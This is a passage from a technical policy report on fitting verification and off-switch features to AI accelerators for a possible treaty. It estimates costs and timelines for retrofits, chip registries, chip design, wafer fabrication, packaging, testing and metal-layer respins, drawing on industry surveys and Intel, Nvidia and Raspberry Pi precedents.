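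### Retrofitting, registering and scrapping

Adding a device to existing accelerators avoids the wait for new chips to displace old ones. In their roadmap, Petrie and Aarne put the added processor in the network controller, but they say it could also go into a spare expansion slot or replace the small processor that manages the hardware. The trays in Nvidia's NVL72 system, for example, have eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. An added device may be easier for an attacker to disconnect than one built into the chip, which is another reason for the enclosure.

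Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept cost increases of 1 to 2 percent under ordinary conditions, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with support from senior leaders. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and $35 billion in capital costs. Its owners would therefore accept spending up to $1.75 billion on a retrofit if regulations required it, or up to $7 billion with support from senior leaders. New chips with the same computing power would cost about $7.5 billion at the rate above, so a $7 billion retrofit would save little money, although it could still save time.

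Chips that nobody replaces or retrofits would have to be registered. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records and any registries that governments already keep. Inspectors would visit a random sample to check that the registered owner still has each chip and is not using it in a powerful undeclared cluster. They would also look for unregistered clusters at data centers. Aarne and Petrie expect the registry to cost little to run. They think it could cover most data center chips fairly easily, since a small number of multinational companies own the vast majority and already have to keep records for export controls. The chips' location also helps, since Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

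The remaining chips are the ones a cheating state would want most. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $25,000 each, that would buy about 120,000 H100s. Governments could also build secret data centers or press companies to falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie think a census could reduce the missing compute to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as gaming GPUs. They would probably exempt gaming GPUs, arguing that there are too few for a large stockpile and that anyone buying them in bulk would be conspicuous.

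Scrapping is the simplest way to deal with a registered chip, and it removes a smaller share of total compute as coverage rises. If governments ordered owners to destroy all unequipped chips one year after the first equipped ones shipped, the world would lose 40 percent of its AI compute and need almost seven months to regrow it at 2.5 times a year. If governments waited until equipped chips provided 90 percent of compute, the world would lose 10 percent and recover in about six weeks. Owners might accept the later order much more readily, but inspectors would need a reliable census by then to know whether everyone had complied.

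## How long chip design takes: industry surveys and product schedules

If AI compute keeps growing at its recent pace, most of it could have a new feature within a year after the first chips with that feature ship. If the feature is on the die, when those chips ship depends on how long they take to design. Chip design takes years and usually runs late, even when companies have strong commercial reasons to hurry.

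### How often chip projects go wrong

The best public data come from a survey of chip engineers that Wilson Research Group conducts every two years for Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* covers 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on chips with fixed circuits, the category that includes accelerators. Only 5 percent of this group reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production.

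| Survey year | Projects behind schedule | First-silicon success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical of earlier surveys | About two-thirds | About 30% |
| 2022 | 66% | 24% |
| 2024 | 75% | 14% |
| 2026 | Most | 5% |

The fall between 2022 and 2024 may partly reflect a change in who answered. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) reports that the survey used to recruit from industry mailing lists and now uses a commercial sample provider. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, so the latest fall is harder to dismiss. Five percent of 320 is only 16 people, but at the 2024 rate it would have been about 46.

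Many of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are harder to get right than most chips. This makes the result more relevant to verification features, even if it exaggerates the trouble across the industry. Siemens also has a commercial interest in the problem looking severe, since it sells tools to solve it.

Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, an article on the 2024 survey, reports that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins and budget for them. Every respin still adds factory time, so a realistic schedule for a crash program should include at least one.

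Logic errors are still a major cause of respins, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), but participants also blamed firmware, security, power and timing. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another design-software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that in the 2024 survey, 70 percent of respins came from design errors caused by specification changes. Such changes are a particular danger for a treaty feature, because diplomats could still be negotiating what the chip has to prove while engineers are designing it. Governments could reduce the risk by fixing the technical requirements early and leaving later changes to firmware.

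The survey began tracking security flaws in 2020. Siemens' *Part 12* (2023), an installment of the 2022 results, suggests that they had become a less common cause of respins, but Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that they were rising again in 2024. These figures count only flaws that somebody found before production. A chip with a weakness that only a skilled attacker would notice can pass every ordinary test and count as a first-silicon success.

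Experience seems to matter too. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* finds the decline especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including carmakers and large cloud companies. Nvidia may therefore do better than the survey average, while a new group set up to build a security processor might do worse.

### Why a yearly release does not mean a one-year design

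Nvidia announced its Blackwell accelerators in March 2024 and began shipping them late that year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) lists Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Nvidia updates its AI accelerators every year but introduces a new architecture only about every two years.

Rubin's progress shows how long the late stages take:

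- By August 2025, engineers had taped out the Rubin GPU and the processor that accompanies it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* (2025).
- TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025) relays a press report that trial production would start that October and that Nvidia expected to complete the final design by March 2026.
- In February 2026, Nvidia sent the first samples to customers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (2026) reports.
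- In early June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared the platform in full production, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*.
- In November, Nvidia reported $20 billion in revenue from Rubin's first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

So about a year passed between tape-out and large-scale sales, even though Nvidia had strong incentives to go faster. If the press report was right, Nvidia allowed about seven months after tape-out to finish the design, which would be consistent with a planned respin.

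If a major architectural change takes Nvidia three years, as Petrie and Aarne's sources said, and the work from tape-out onward takes one year, as with Rubin, about two years remain for everything before tape-out. A company that spends three years on each product can still release one every year by working on three at once. In August 2025, Nvidia was increasing production of Blackwell Ultra while the factory made the first Rubin chips, and Nvidia already had later products on its roadmap.

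Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has cut the release cycle for its central processors from four years to two, probably by adding a design team. If it did add a team, each processor may still take four years to design, with the two teams taking turns to release one. The extra spending would then have made new processors more frequent without shortening the time needed to design each one.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling accelerators, has also moved to yearly releases. It launched the MI300X in December 2023, the MI325X in late 2024 and the MI350 series in mid-2025. The MI325X was mostly an MI300X with more and faster memory. Engineers can't add a circuit to the compute die in a release like that, so they have fewer chances to add a new feature than there are releases.

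### When a new block misses a generation

Engineers can add a new block without a respin until tape-out, but the practical deadline is earlier and depends on the block. A block that affects many parts of the chip, such as a monitor on every path to memory, has to be in the architecture from the start. Engineers could add a small, self-contained root of trust later, until they settle the floorplan early in physical design. The floorplan assigns each block its area, power and connections.

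Nvidia has not published these dates for Feynman, but Rubin's schedule allows a rough estimate. If Feynman ships in the second half of 2028 and, like Rubin, needs a year after tape-out, it will tape out in the second half of 2027. On a three-year schedule, its designers would have been working for a year or more by the end of 2026. A crash program that began then would have six to twelve months to specify, design and check a block and fit it into the layout. That might be enough for a modest block that reuses an existing design, but is very unlikely to be enough for thousands of security blocks spread across the die.

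A crash program probably couldn't add verification features to Rubin Ultra, since a 2027 product on the same schedule would have taped out by the end of 2026. But the 2027 date is uncertain. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reports that Huang did not address rumors that the racks for Rubin Ultra would be delayed to 2028, though Nvidia said its roadmap was intact.

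If a block misses Feynman and Nvidia keeps to its release schedule, the next new architecture would arrive in 2030. An update in 2029 might offer an earlier chance, but only if it includes new compute dies. A program starting at the end of 2026 would wait about two years for its first equipped chip if its block is ready in time for Feynman, and up to four if the block is even a month late.

Moving the feature to the network controller does not avoid this problem if Nvidia makes the controller. Rubin's controller, the ConnectX-9, was in the factory at the same time as the GPU, and Tom's Hardware lists its successor for 2028, alongside Feynman. A separate device from another supplier would not have to wait for either chip.

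Governments have two ways to make the security block less likely to miss Feynman. They could ask Nvidia on the first day to reserve space and connections for the block, so that layout could proceed while other engineers finished its logic. They could also order Nvidia to delay Feynman until the block was ready. A six-month delay would be much shorter than a two-year wait for the next architecture, but Nvidia would presumably sell more Rubin chips without the block in the meantime, unless the order covered those too.

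### What money can shorten before tape-out

Architecture is the hardest stage to speed up by hiring, because a small group has to agree on how the parts will work together. Governments can help by deciding quickly what a verification feature must prove and which attacks it must withstand.

Logic design goes faster if engineers start with a block that already works. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, on the 2022 survey, reports that reused blocks contributed less to functional flaws than design errors did. A team that starts from an open-source root of trust can concentrate on connecting it to the accelerator. But the connections are still new, and they are a common source of problems. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how the finished product can fail even when every block passes its own checks, because the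 blocks interact in ways nobody specified.

Design verification is the stage where extra spending can help most. Siemens EDA found that verification takes 49 percent of project time on average for chips with fixed circuits, which would be about one year of the two before tape-out. Many tests are independent, so a company with ten times as many computers can run far more of them overnight. It can also buy more emulators, machines that run a copy of the design much faster than software simulation can. With emulators, firmware engineers can start months before the first chip exists.

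Outside specialists can also find faults quickly. Ashish Darbari of Axiomise, a design verification company, told Semiconductor Engineering that his teams typically find mishandled error cases in their first two or three weeks on a project, because the designers ran out of time to look for them. A government could pay several such teams to examine a security block independently. But the designers then have to understand each fault, correct it and repeat the affected tests, and more computers shorten only part of that cycle.

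Physical design has a similar loop. Engineers can try several layouts at once, but moving a block to shorten one wire may lengthen another, and each round depends on what they learned from the last. Changes at this stage can also harm security. Darbari warns that a power optimization can leave some signal values unspecified, and the finished chip may then allow access to parts of the design that should be off limits.

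### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. Communication also grows faster than the team, since 20 engineers form 190 possible pairs and 30 form 435. Some tasks also cannot be divided among more people.

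Suppose 20 chip engineers have six months of work left, and a manager adds ten more. The newcomers spend two months learning the design, which occupies five of the original engineers, and then all 30 work at full speed. Not counting time lost to extra communication, the team finishes in five months instead of six. If only three months of work had been left, the new engineers would have saved no time. With two months left, they would have delayed the project by about ten days.

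So the law depends heavily on timing, and Brooks himself called it an oversimplification. In the 1995 edition of his book, he discussed a simulation study by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, which found that adding people to a late project always raises its cost but does not always delay it. People who join early have time to make up for the work lost to training them, and people who already know the design need little training. The law also applies less to work with a clear boundary, such as trying to break a finished block.

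A government might see its crash program as a new project, while the chip company might see it as a late change to an existing one. The Feynman team would have to add a new security block midway through the design while explaining that design to newcomers. It would be better for the newcomers to build and test the block separately, and for a few engineers who already know the accelerator to connect it.

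Those engineers are scarce. Semiconductor Engineering describes a continuing talent shortage, and Matt Graham of Cadence, a third design-software company, says that some firms have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. Clarke reports that some demanding projects need five design verification engineers for every designer. A government could move experienced engineers off commercial projects in weeks, much faster than it could train new ones. Those projects would fall behind, but a government might accept that in an emergency.

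### What AI tools have changed so far

Most chip designers use AI, but few use it extensively. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of the 604 participants said they used AI or machine learning in design verification beyond trials, but only 9.0 percent described it as broadly integrated into their work. The survey's definition of AI was broad enough that it could include optimization methods that predate chatbots. The leading uses were finding the causes of faults, writing tests and analyzing which behaviors the tests had covered.

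These percentages measure adoption. Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging, but these are their own impressions, and the survey did not time projects with and without AI. Vendors make stronger claims. Semiconductor Engineering says that some work has gone from days to minutes with Synopsys's AI assistants. Even if this is accurate, it describes selected tasks and does not show how much sooner a chip reached tape-out.

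If design verification takes one year and debugging is half of that, a tool that doubles the speed of debugging saves at most three months. It saves less if engineers spend time checking the tool's answers, or if another team's work holds up tape-out. A tool that doubled the speed of all design verification would save up to six months, but it would not shorten Rubin's year between tape-out and large-scale sales.

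Most projects in the 2026 survey were still late and nearly all needed a respin, despite any time AI tools saved. Results might have been worse without the tools, since chips were also getting more complicated, and AI is improving so quickly that the survey could soon be out of date. A crash program should use AI tools, especially to look for flaws in a new security block. But nothing the survey measured would justify planning to finish a design in one year when it now takes engineers two.

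## How fast a wafer can be processed, packaged and tested

Rubin took a year to go from tape-out to large-scale sales, and much of that time was spent in factories, where each chip is built, packaged and tested in that order. A crash program could probably get a small batch of wafers through fabrication in about one month instead of three, but it couldn't do the same for volume production.

### Why a wafer takes months

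To make one mask layer, the factory deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine shines a pattern onto the resist, and a chemical washes away part of the resist. Other machines etch the uncovered film, clean off the remaining resist and measure the result before the next layer begins. An advanced chip takes 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. Some patterns are too fine to print in one exposure, and one of these could need 60 operations.

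Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, and none can leave a machine until the whole lot is done. Robert Leachman, who studies factory operations at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a lithography machine might need only one minute per wafer but still hold the lot for 45 minutes. The lot then waits for the next machine, and this waiting takes up more of a wafer's time than anything else.

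The total time from start to finish is the cycle time. The raw process time is how long the lot would take if every machine were free when it arrived. Engineers call the ratio between them the X-factor:

cycle time = raw process time × X-factor

ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2005), part of a semiconductor industry roadmap, gives an example in which a batch of wafers takes 1.6 days per mask layer and the X-factor (total time divided by raw process time) is 3.2. The raw process time is half a day per layer, and the batch spends the other 1.1 days waiting.

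For a whole wafer, the usual estimate is:

cycle time = mask layers × days per layer

WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses about 81 masks in its 5-nanometer process. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a version of that process. Leachman says factories average 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8, so 81 layers would take 65 to 122 days.

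Public figures for hot lots, the batches that jump the queue at every machine, are harder to find. ITRS set hot-lot targets for years up to 2020, and the table applies them to 81 layers. The row without queuing is the ordinary target divided by its X-factor of 3, the ratio of total cycle time to processing time alone.

| Type of lot | Days per layer | Time for 81 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 25 wafers | 1.05 | 85 days |
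| Hot, 25 wafers | 0.39 | 32 days |
| No queuing at all, 25 wafers | 0.35 | 28 days |
| Super-hot, about 5 wafers | 0.30 | 24 days |

The super-hot lot beats the 25-wafer lot that never queues because its wafers spend less time waiting for one another.

These were targets rather than measurements, and they assumed a move to larger wafers that never happened. The ordinary figure at least falls within Leachman's range. It also fits the schedule for TSMC's 3-nanometer process. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected production to start in the second half of 2022 but revenue only in early 2023, because of cycle time.

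The minimum is less certain. SemiWiki forum member jms_embedded used published cycle times and X-factors to estimate a raw process time of 5 to 16 hours per layer, or 17 to 54 days for 81 layers. If the true time is near the top of this range, a hot lot would take almost two months. Newer processes may also have more layers. With 100 layers, the targets give 105 days for an ordinary lot and 39 for a hot one.

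Better machines reduce the minimum, but over years. Extreme ultraviolet lithography can print in one exposure some patterns that used to need several. WikiChip Fuse estimates that without it, the 5-nanometer process would have needed about 115 masks, 34 more than it uses. At 1.05 days per mask, that saves about five weeks. Moving wafers through the factory one at a time would also help, since none would wait for the rest of its lot. But IRDS's *Factory Integration* (2023), from the successor to the 2005 roadmap, says this change is not happening as soon as expected and may never happen on a large scale.

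### What a place at the front of the queue costs

When a hot lot reaches a machine, it goes ahead of everything waiting there. For a super-hot lot, the factory also keeps the next machines free and takes fewer measurements. Measuring less adds some risk, because the factory may not notice a fault until it has finished the wafer.

Some TSMC customers pay up to double the normal price for priority, according to a JPMorgan analysis reported by Fudzilla (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the normal price at about $18,500 for a wafer in TSMC's 4-nanometer process, so a hot lot of 25 wafers might cost $925,000 instead of $462,500. If each wafer yielded 50 working dies, the lot would supply 1,250, which is plenty for prototypes. The extra cost would be small for a government, which might be able to use legal priority instead if the factory were under its jurisdiction.

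Hot lots delay other customers' wafers. INFICON's *New Metric* explains that the time a machine spends on a hot lot adds to the wait of every lot already in the queue. If ten lots are waiting for a machine that takes 45 minutes per lot, one hot lot delays each of them by 45 minutes, or seven and a half hours in total.

Suppose that every lot needs the same machine time and that priority only changes the order in which lots are processed. Total waiting time then stays the same, so any waiting that the hot lots avoid is added to the other lots. If every lot in a factory takes 85 days at first, making 5 percent of them hot would mean the rest take 88 days, and making 10 percent hot would raise that to 91. If half the lots were hot, the rest would take almost 140 days. The hot lots would also start to queue behind one another, and once every lot was hot, they would all take 85 days again.

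The real limit is lower because machines produce nothing while they wait for a super-hot lot. ITRS assumed that about 5 percent of lots would be hot and 1 percent super-hot. Fudzilla reports that rush orders make up about 10 percent of TSMC's production, though they may not all get the same priority. TSMC may therefore not have room for many more rush lots. A few prototype lots would make no difference, since a factory that makes 160,000 wafers a month handles 6,400 lots in that time.

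Governments could speed up every lot by running a factory below capacity. Michael Lercel of ASML, which makes lithography machines, told Semiconductor Engineering that a factory with very low utilization can run at raw process times. In a standard approximation, waiting is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of time machines are busy. At 80 percent utilization, ITRS gives an X-factor (total cycle time divided by raw process time) of 3.2. At 50 percent, the approximation gives 1.55, which would cut the time for 81 layers from 91 days to 44.

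But the factory would make three-eighths fewer wafers every month. It would deliver its first wafers almost seven weeks sooner, but a factory that stayed at 80 percent would overtake it in total output about five and a half months after both started. Staying at 80 percent is therefore better for an agreement that requires most of the world's compute to have a feature.

Extra capacity is scarce too. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reports that TSMC had reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in its 3-nanometer process and still could not meet demand. TSMC does not normally expand a process once it reaches its planned capacity, but TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) says it is expanding this one. TSMC's second factory in Arizona is due to start volume production of 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027, and one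 in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028.

A feature on the die needs few extra wafers, because the same production lines would make accelerators with the feature instead of ones without it, and a small security block would take up little of each die. Shortages matter more if governments want to replace old chips faster than the market would, because that requires more accelerators in total.

### Packaging and memory

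In its model of the supply chain, Epoch AI assumes ten weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of an accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14. It estimates that testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and final testing take about eight more. These estimates describe ordinary commercial production, and a small priority batch could presumably go faster.

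Nearly all leading accelerators use TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") packaging, which connects the logic dies to high-bandwidth memory through a thin base. According to industry figures collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts expect it to reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. Packaging has been a bottleneck for the industry despite this growth, so chips with verification features would have to displace other products.

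Memory has to arrive before packaging can start. It was in short supply in 2025, when the market grew to about $35 billion from $18 billion the year before. Accelerators are sold 8 to 16 weeks after their memory is used in production, according to Epoch AI. But memory chips don't depend on the new feature, so suppliers can make them while engineers are still designing the logic die. Nvidia already buys memory ahead of time. It held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch assumes that the portion for data center chips was mostly memory.

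A separate security processor could avoid much of this. A simple one, such as a device that only proves location, needs no high-bandwidth memory and could use an older manufacturing process and a conventional package. A 28-nanometer chip has 40 to 50 mask layers, according to Semiconductor Engineering. At the roadmap's rates, 45 layers would take 47 days in an ordinary lot and 18 days in a hot lot. The processor that Petrie and Aarne want for checking an accelerator's calculations would have to be much faster, so it might need a newer process.

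### Electrical tests and the 1,000-hour wait

The factory tests each die electrically before it is packaged. Skipping this test would save some days but waste scarce parts, because a bad die can ruin the memory attached to it. After packaging, engineers run samples at different temperatures, voltages and speeds to find out which conditions make them fail. More test stations and round-the-clock shifts can speed this up, but engineers still need time to understand each fault.

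JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*, from the industry's main standards body, sets baseline reliability tests for new products and for changes to existing ones. In the usual test of operating life, engineers run samples at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. More equipment doesn't shorten this, because each sample has to age for the full 1,000 hours.

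Harsher conditions can shorten some tests. For parts that absorb moisture quickly enough, JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* counts 96 hours at 130°C and 85 percent humidity as at least 1,000 hours at 85°C and the same humidity. That shortens the test from six weeks to four days. The operating-life test is harder to shorten because it already uses heat to speed up aging, and too much heat can cause failures that would not occur in a data center.

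A small change, such as a new block on a familiar die, may require fewer tests than a new product, because the JEDEC standard has separate requirements for families of related products and for different kinds of change. A government could also accept chips before the tests end and replace any that fail. This is riskier for a verification feature than for most circuits, since inspectors might mistake a worn-out security block for a tampered one. The tests don't cover security, and the people who try to break the block will need their own samples.

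### What can overlap

The table adds up the stages for a chip with 81 mask layers, ending with the operating-life test. The priority column uses the hot-lot time for fabrication and the short end of Epoch's range for packaging. The time for masks is based on an industry survey in Semiconductor Engineering, which gave an expected time of about nine and a half days for one advanced mask. The table's figure assumes that the mask shop works on many masks at once.

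| Stage | Ordinary pace | With priority | What a crash program could change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masks | 10 days | 10 days | Start the first layers while the shop makes later masks |
| Wafer fabrication | 85 days | 32 days | Remove queues, but only for a few lots |
| Finished wafer to finished accelerator | 70 days | 56 days | Buy memory and reserve packaging in advance |
| Operating-life test | 42 days | 42 days | Run it during volume production, or accept chips early |
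| Total | 207 days | 140 days | |

Rubin's first customer samples came about six months after tape-out. The first three stages take about five and a half months at the ordinary pace and a little over three with priority. Nvidia had strong reason to pay for priority, so engineers probably spent a good part of those six months testing and correcting the chip.

A cautious company would wait for the samples to pass before starting volume production. If it ran the samples as a hot lot and the volume wafers as ordinary lots, its first volume accelerators would be ready 295 days after tape-out. A crash program could instead start the volume wafers alongside the hot lot. The samples would pass their 1,000-hour operating-life test on day 140, so the test would not delay the first volume accelerators, which would be ready on day 165, more than four months sooner than under the cautious plan.

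The risk in starting wafers early is that the samples may not pass. At Epoch AI's price of about $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer, starting 10,000 wafers early puts $200 million at risk, along with about 6 percent of a month's output from a process that is already short of capacity. The hot lot limits the potential loss somewhat, because it comes out of the factory after 32 days, when the ordinary wafers still have about 50 of their 81 layers to go. If tests on its wafers reveal a serious fault, the factory can stop work on the rest, and engineers may be able to reuse part-finished wafers in a respin.

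Nearly all projects in Siemens EDA's 2026 survey needed a respin, so starting volume production before testing samples would usually fail with the first version of a chip. It makes more sense with the second. Suppose the program uses a hot lot for the first version, gets samples after 98 days, spends a month finding and correcting faults, and then starts volume production of the corrected version without waiting for new samples. The first volume accelerators would be ready after about 293 days, or a little under ten months. That is two or three months faster than Rubin, if one month is enough to find the faults and the second version works.

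## Changing a chip late: engineering change orders and metal-layer respins

A factory makes a chip's transistors first and the wiring above them afterward. If engineers can correct a fault by changing only the wiring, the respin can start from wafers that already have transistors. Intel once shipped corrected chips this way about three weeks after confirming a fault. Adding a verification feature this late is much harder, because most such features need circuits that aren't on those wafers.

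### Why the wiring can wait

The transistors at the bottom of a chip form small standard circuits called cells, such as a logic gate or a one-bit store. The wires above connect these cells, so new wiring can change what the chip does without moving any transistors. In a metal-only respin, the mask shop remakes only the masks for the wiring layers that change. A full respin can change the transistors too, but it needs a new set of masks and new wafers.

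A chip company can ask the factory to stop processing some early wafers just after the transistor layers and store them. If the first samples have a fault that new wiring can fix, the factory finishes the stored wafers with the new masks. The factory cannot fix a wafer that already has the faulty layer.

The table gives the estimated factory time for each kind of change, based on TSMC's 81 layers and the industry roadmap's targets for days per layer. It assumes about half the layers are wiring.

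| What changes | Layers still to make | Ordinary lot | Hot lot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors and wiring | 81 | 85 days | 32 days |
| All the wiring | 40 | 42 days | 16 days |
| The top ten layers only | 10 | 11 days | 4 days |

Stored wafers therefore save about six weeks at the ordinary pace and a little over two with priority. They don't shorten mask making, packaging or testing.

They also save money. A change to five layers needs five new masks instead of 81, and masks for the upper layers tend to be cheaper because their patterns are coarser. A full respin also means scrapping the wafers in progress. Epoch AI puts the cost of a finished 4-nanometer wafer at $18,500, so 10,000 half-finished ones might represent $90 million of work.

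### How engineers make the edit

An engineering change order, or ECO, is a small late edit to a finished design. *PACT* (2026), which concerns programmable chips, describes ECOs as local changes that disturb the existing design as little as possible. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) explains that the cells available for an edit depend on when it happens. Before the masks are made, engineers can add new cells in the gaps between existing ones. Every digital layout has these gaps because design software spreads the cells out to leave room for wires. After manufacture, engineers can use only the cells already on the wafer, so designers usually include spare cells that do nothing until new wiring connects them.

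The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers edit the description of the chip's logic and simulate the change.
2. Software compares the old logic with the new and produces a patch, a small set of gates and connections that turns one into the other.
3. Engineers find a place for the patch, either in the gaps or in spare cells close to the wires they need.
4. They reroute the wires nearby, on as few layers as they can.
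5. They check that the layout matches the edited logic and repeat the usual physical design checks. If something fails, they go back to an earlier step.
6. The mask shop makes new masks for the layers that changed, and the factory finishes the stored wafers.

The loop in the middle can take many rounds. In *WaveletECO*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose each repair from the results of the last one. They estimate that it costs 1/147 as much to run as GPT-6 Astra, but this saving is in computing cost, and the model repairs timing and electrical faults in logic that is already settled. *PACT* describes late tuning of programmable chips as heavily reliant on repeated work by experts.

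### Four changes to the wiring

Cougar Point was an Intel support chip that connected a PC's processor to its disk drives and other devices. PCs containing it went on sale on January 9, 2011. According to *Intel Discovers Bug in 6-Series Chipset* (Shimpi, 2011), the chip had passed every qualification test, but customers began to report failures after Intel had built more than 100,000. Intel reproduced the fault about a week before the end of January, apparently took a couple of days to find the cause, and halted production on the night of January 30.

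The fault was in one transistor that received too much voltage and could leak more current as it aged. Shimpi (2011) explains in *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* that the transistor was left over from an earlier design and no longer needed, so Intel could cut off its power. SemiAccurate reports that the change was in a high metal layer.

Intel first promised corrected chips for late February. A week later, Intel (2011) moved the date to the middle of the month, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel Shipping Revised Cougar Point Next Week* (2011) gives February 14, citing Intel's notice to customers. Webster (2011), in *Fixed Sandy Bridge chipset 'begins shipping'*, reported that deliveries had begun by February 18. This speed suggests that Intel already had partly finished wafers that had not yet received the faulty layer. Intel still did not expect to recover full volume until April.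 It had reason to hurry because it expected to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements and lose $300 million in revenue.

Two years later, Intel made another, non-emergency metal-layer change to fix a USB fault in its 8 Series chipset. Intel's *Product Change Notification 112101* first went out on April 4, 2013, and forecast samples for April 19, qualification data for July 1 and first deliveries for July 15. That is almost 15 weeks from notice to delivery, compared with two weeks for Cougar Point. The samples were due after 15 days, and most of the remaining time went to testing and using up old stock, so a crash program could save much of that time without speeding up the factory.

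Nvidia's Blackwell is closer to the chips a treaty would cover. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) described major production problems on August 4, 2024. Patel, Chu and Nishball had told clients about the effect on sales on July 22. At the end of August, Nvidia's chief financial officer said the company had changed the GPU's mask to improve yield, the share of chips that come out working (The Next Platform, 2024). In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the problem a design flaw and said it was entirely Nvidia's fault, TechCentral reports.

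Nvidia's statement did not specify the layers. TrendForce cites industry sources who placed the fault in the metal layers and thought it needed no new tape-out. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new Blackwell AI GPUs 'encountering major issues' which require redesign* reports a rumor that the top few wiring layers needed changes, while Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* attributes the fault to the packaging. These accounts are compatible because the chip connects to its package at the top layers.

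Culpium expected the first servers in early December, about 19 weeks after the July 22 report. Nvidia must have known about the flaw earlier, so the full interval was longer. It exceeded Cougar Point's partly because an accelerator needs about ten more weeks of packaging, assembly and testing after its wafer is finished.

The best precedent for late changes to security logic is the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched it in August 2024 and offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from it. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that four entrants had succeeded by the end of the year. The company could not fix two of the flaws without making new silicon. CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs* (2025) reported the corrected version on July 29,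 2025.

That version changed only wiring. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, engineers replaced the chip's built-in startup program and altered the circuits around the memory that stores its keys. They did not fix a weakness in the memory cells themselves, and they left some ordinary faults alone because fixing them would have meant reimplementing the whole design. They made an intermediate version to test some of the fixes before committing to the rest.

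| Chip | Starting point | Corrected product | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cougar Point | Intel reproduces the fault, late January 2011 | Shipments due February 14, 2011 | About 3 weeks |
| Intel 8 Series | Notice to customers, April 4, 2013 | Deliveries forecast for July 15, 2013 | 15 weeks |
| Blackwell | Analysts' report to clients, July 22, 2024 | Servers expected in early December 2024 | At least 19 weeks |
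| RP2350 | Contest closes, end of 2024 | On sale July 29, 2025 | 30 weeks |

The intervals are only roughly comparable because they start from different points. But the fastest fix disconnected one useless transistor, and the slowest changed security functions.

### Would an off-switch fit?

Petrie's off-switch, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is a good test because it uses standard circuit components and he gives its size. Each security block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as a switch that routes data left or right. The block holds an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, and each operation uses some of it. When the allowance runs out, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong. Petrie prefers this to a remote shutdown command because a command can't reliably reach a chip that is offline and shielded.

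To refill its allowance, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer signs the number with a private key, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. An old license can't be reused because the number changes each time. The chip also holds no secret that an attacker could copy.

The signature checker needs roughly 9,000 gates and accounts for nearly all of the block's 40,000 transistors. The random-number source needs fewer than 100 gates.

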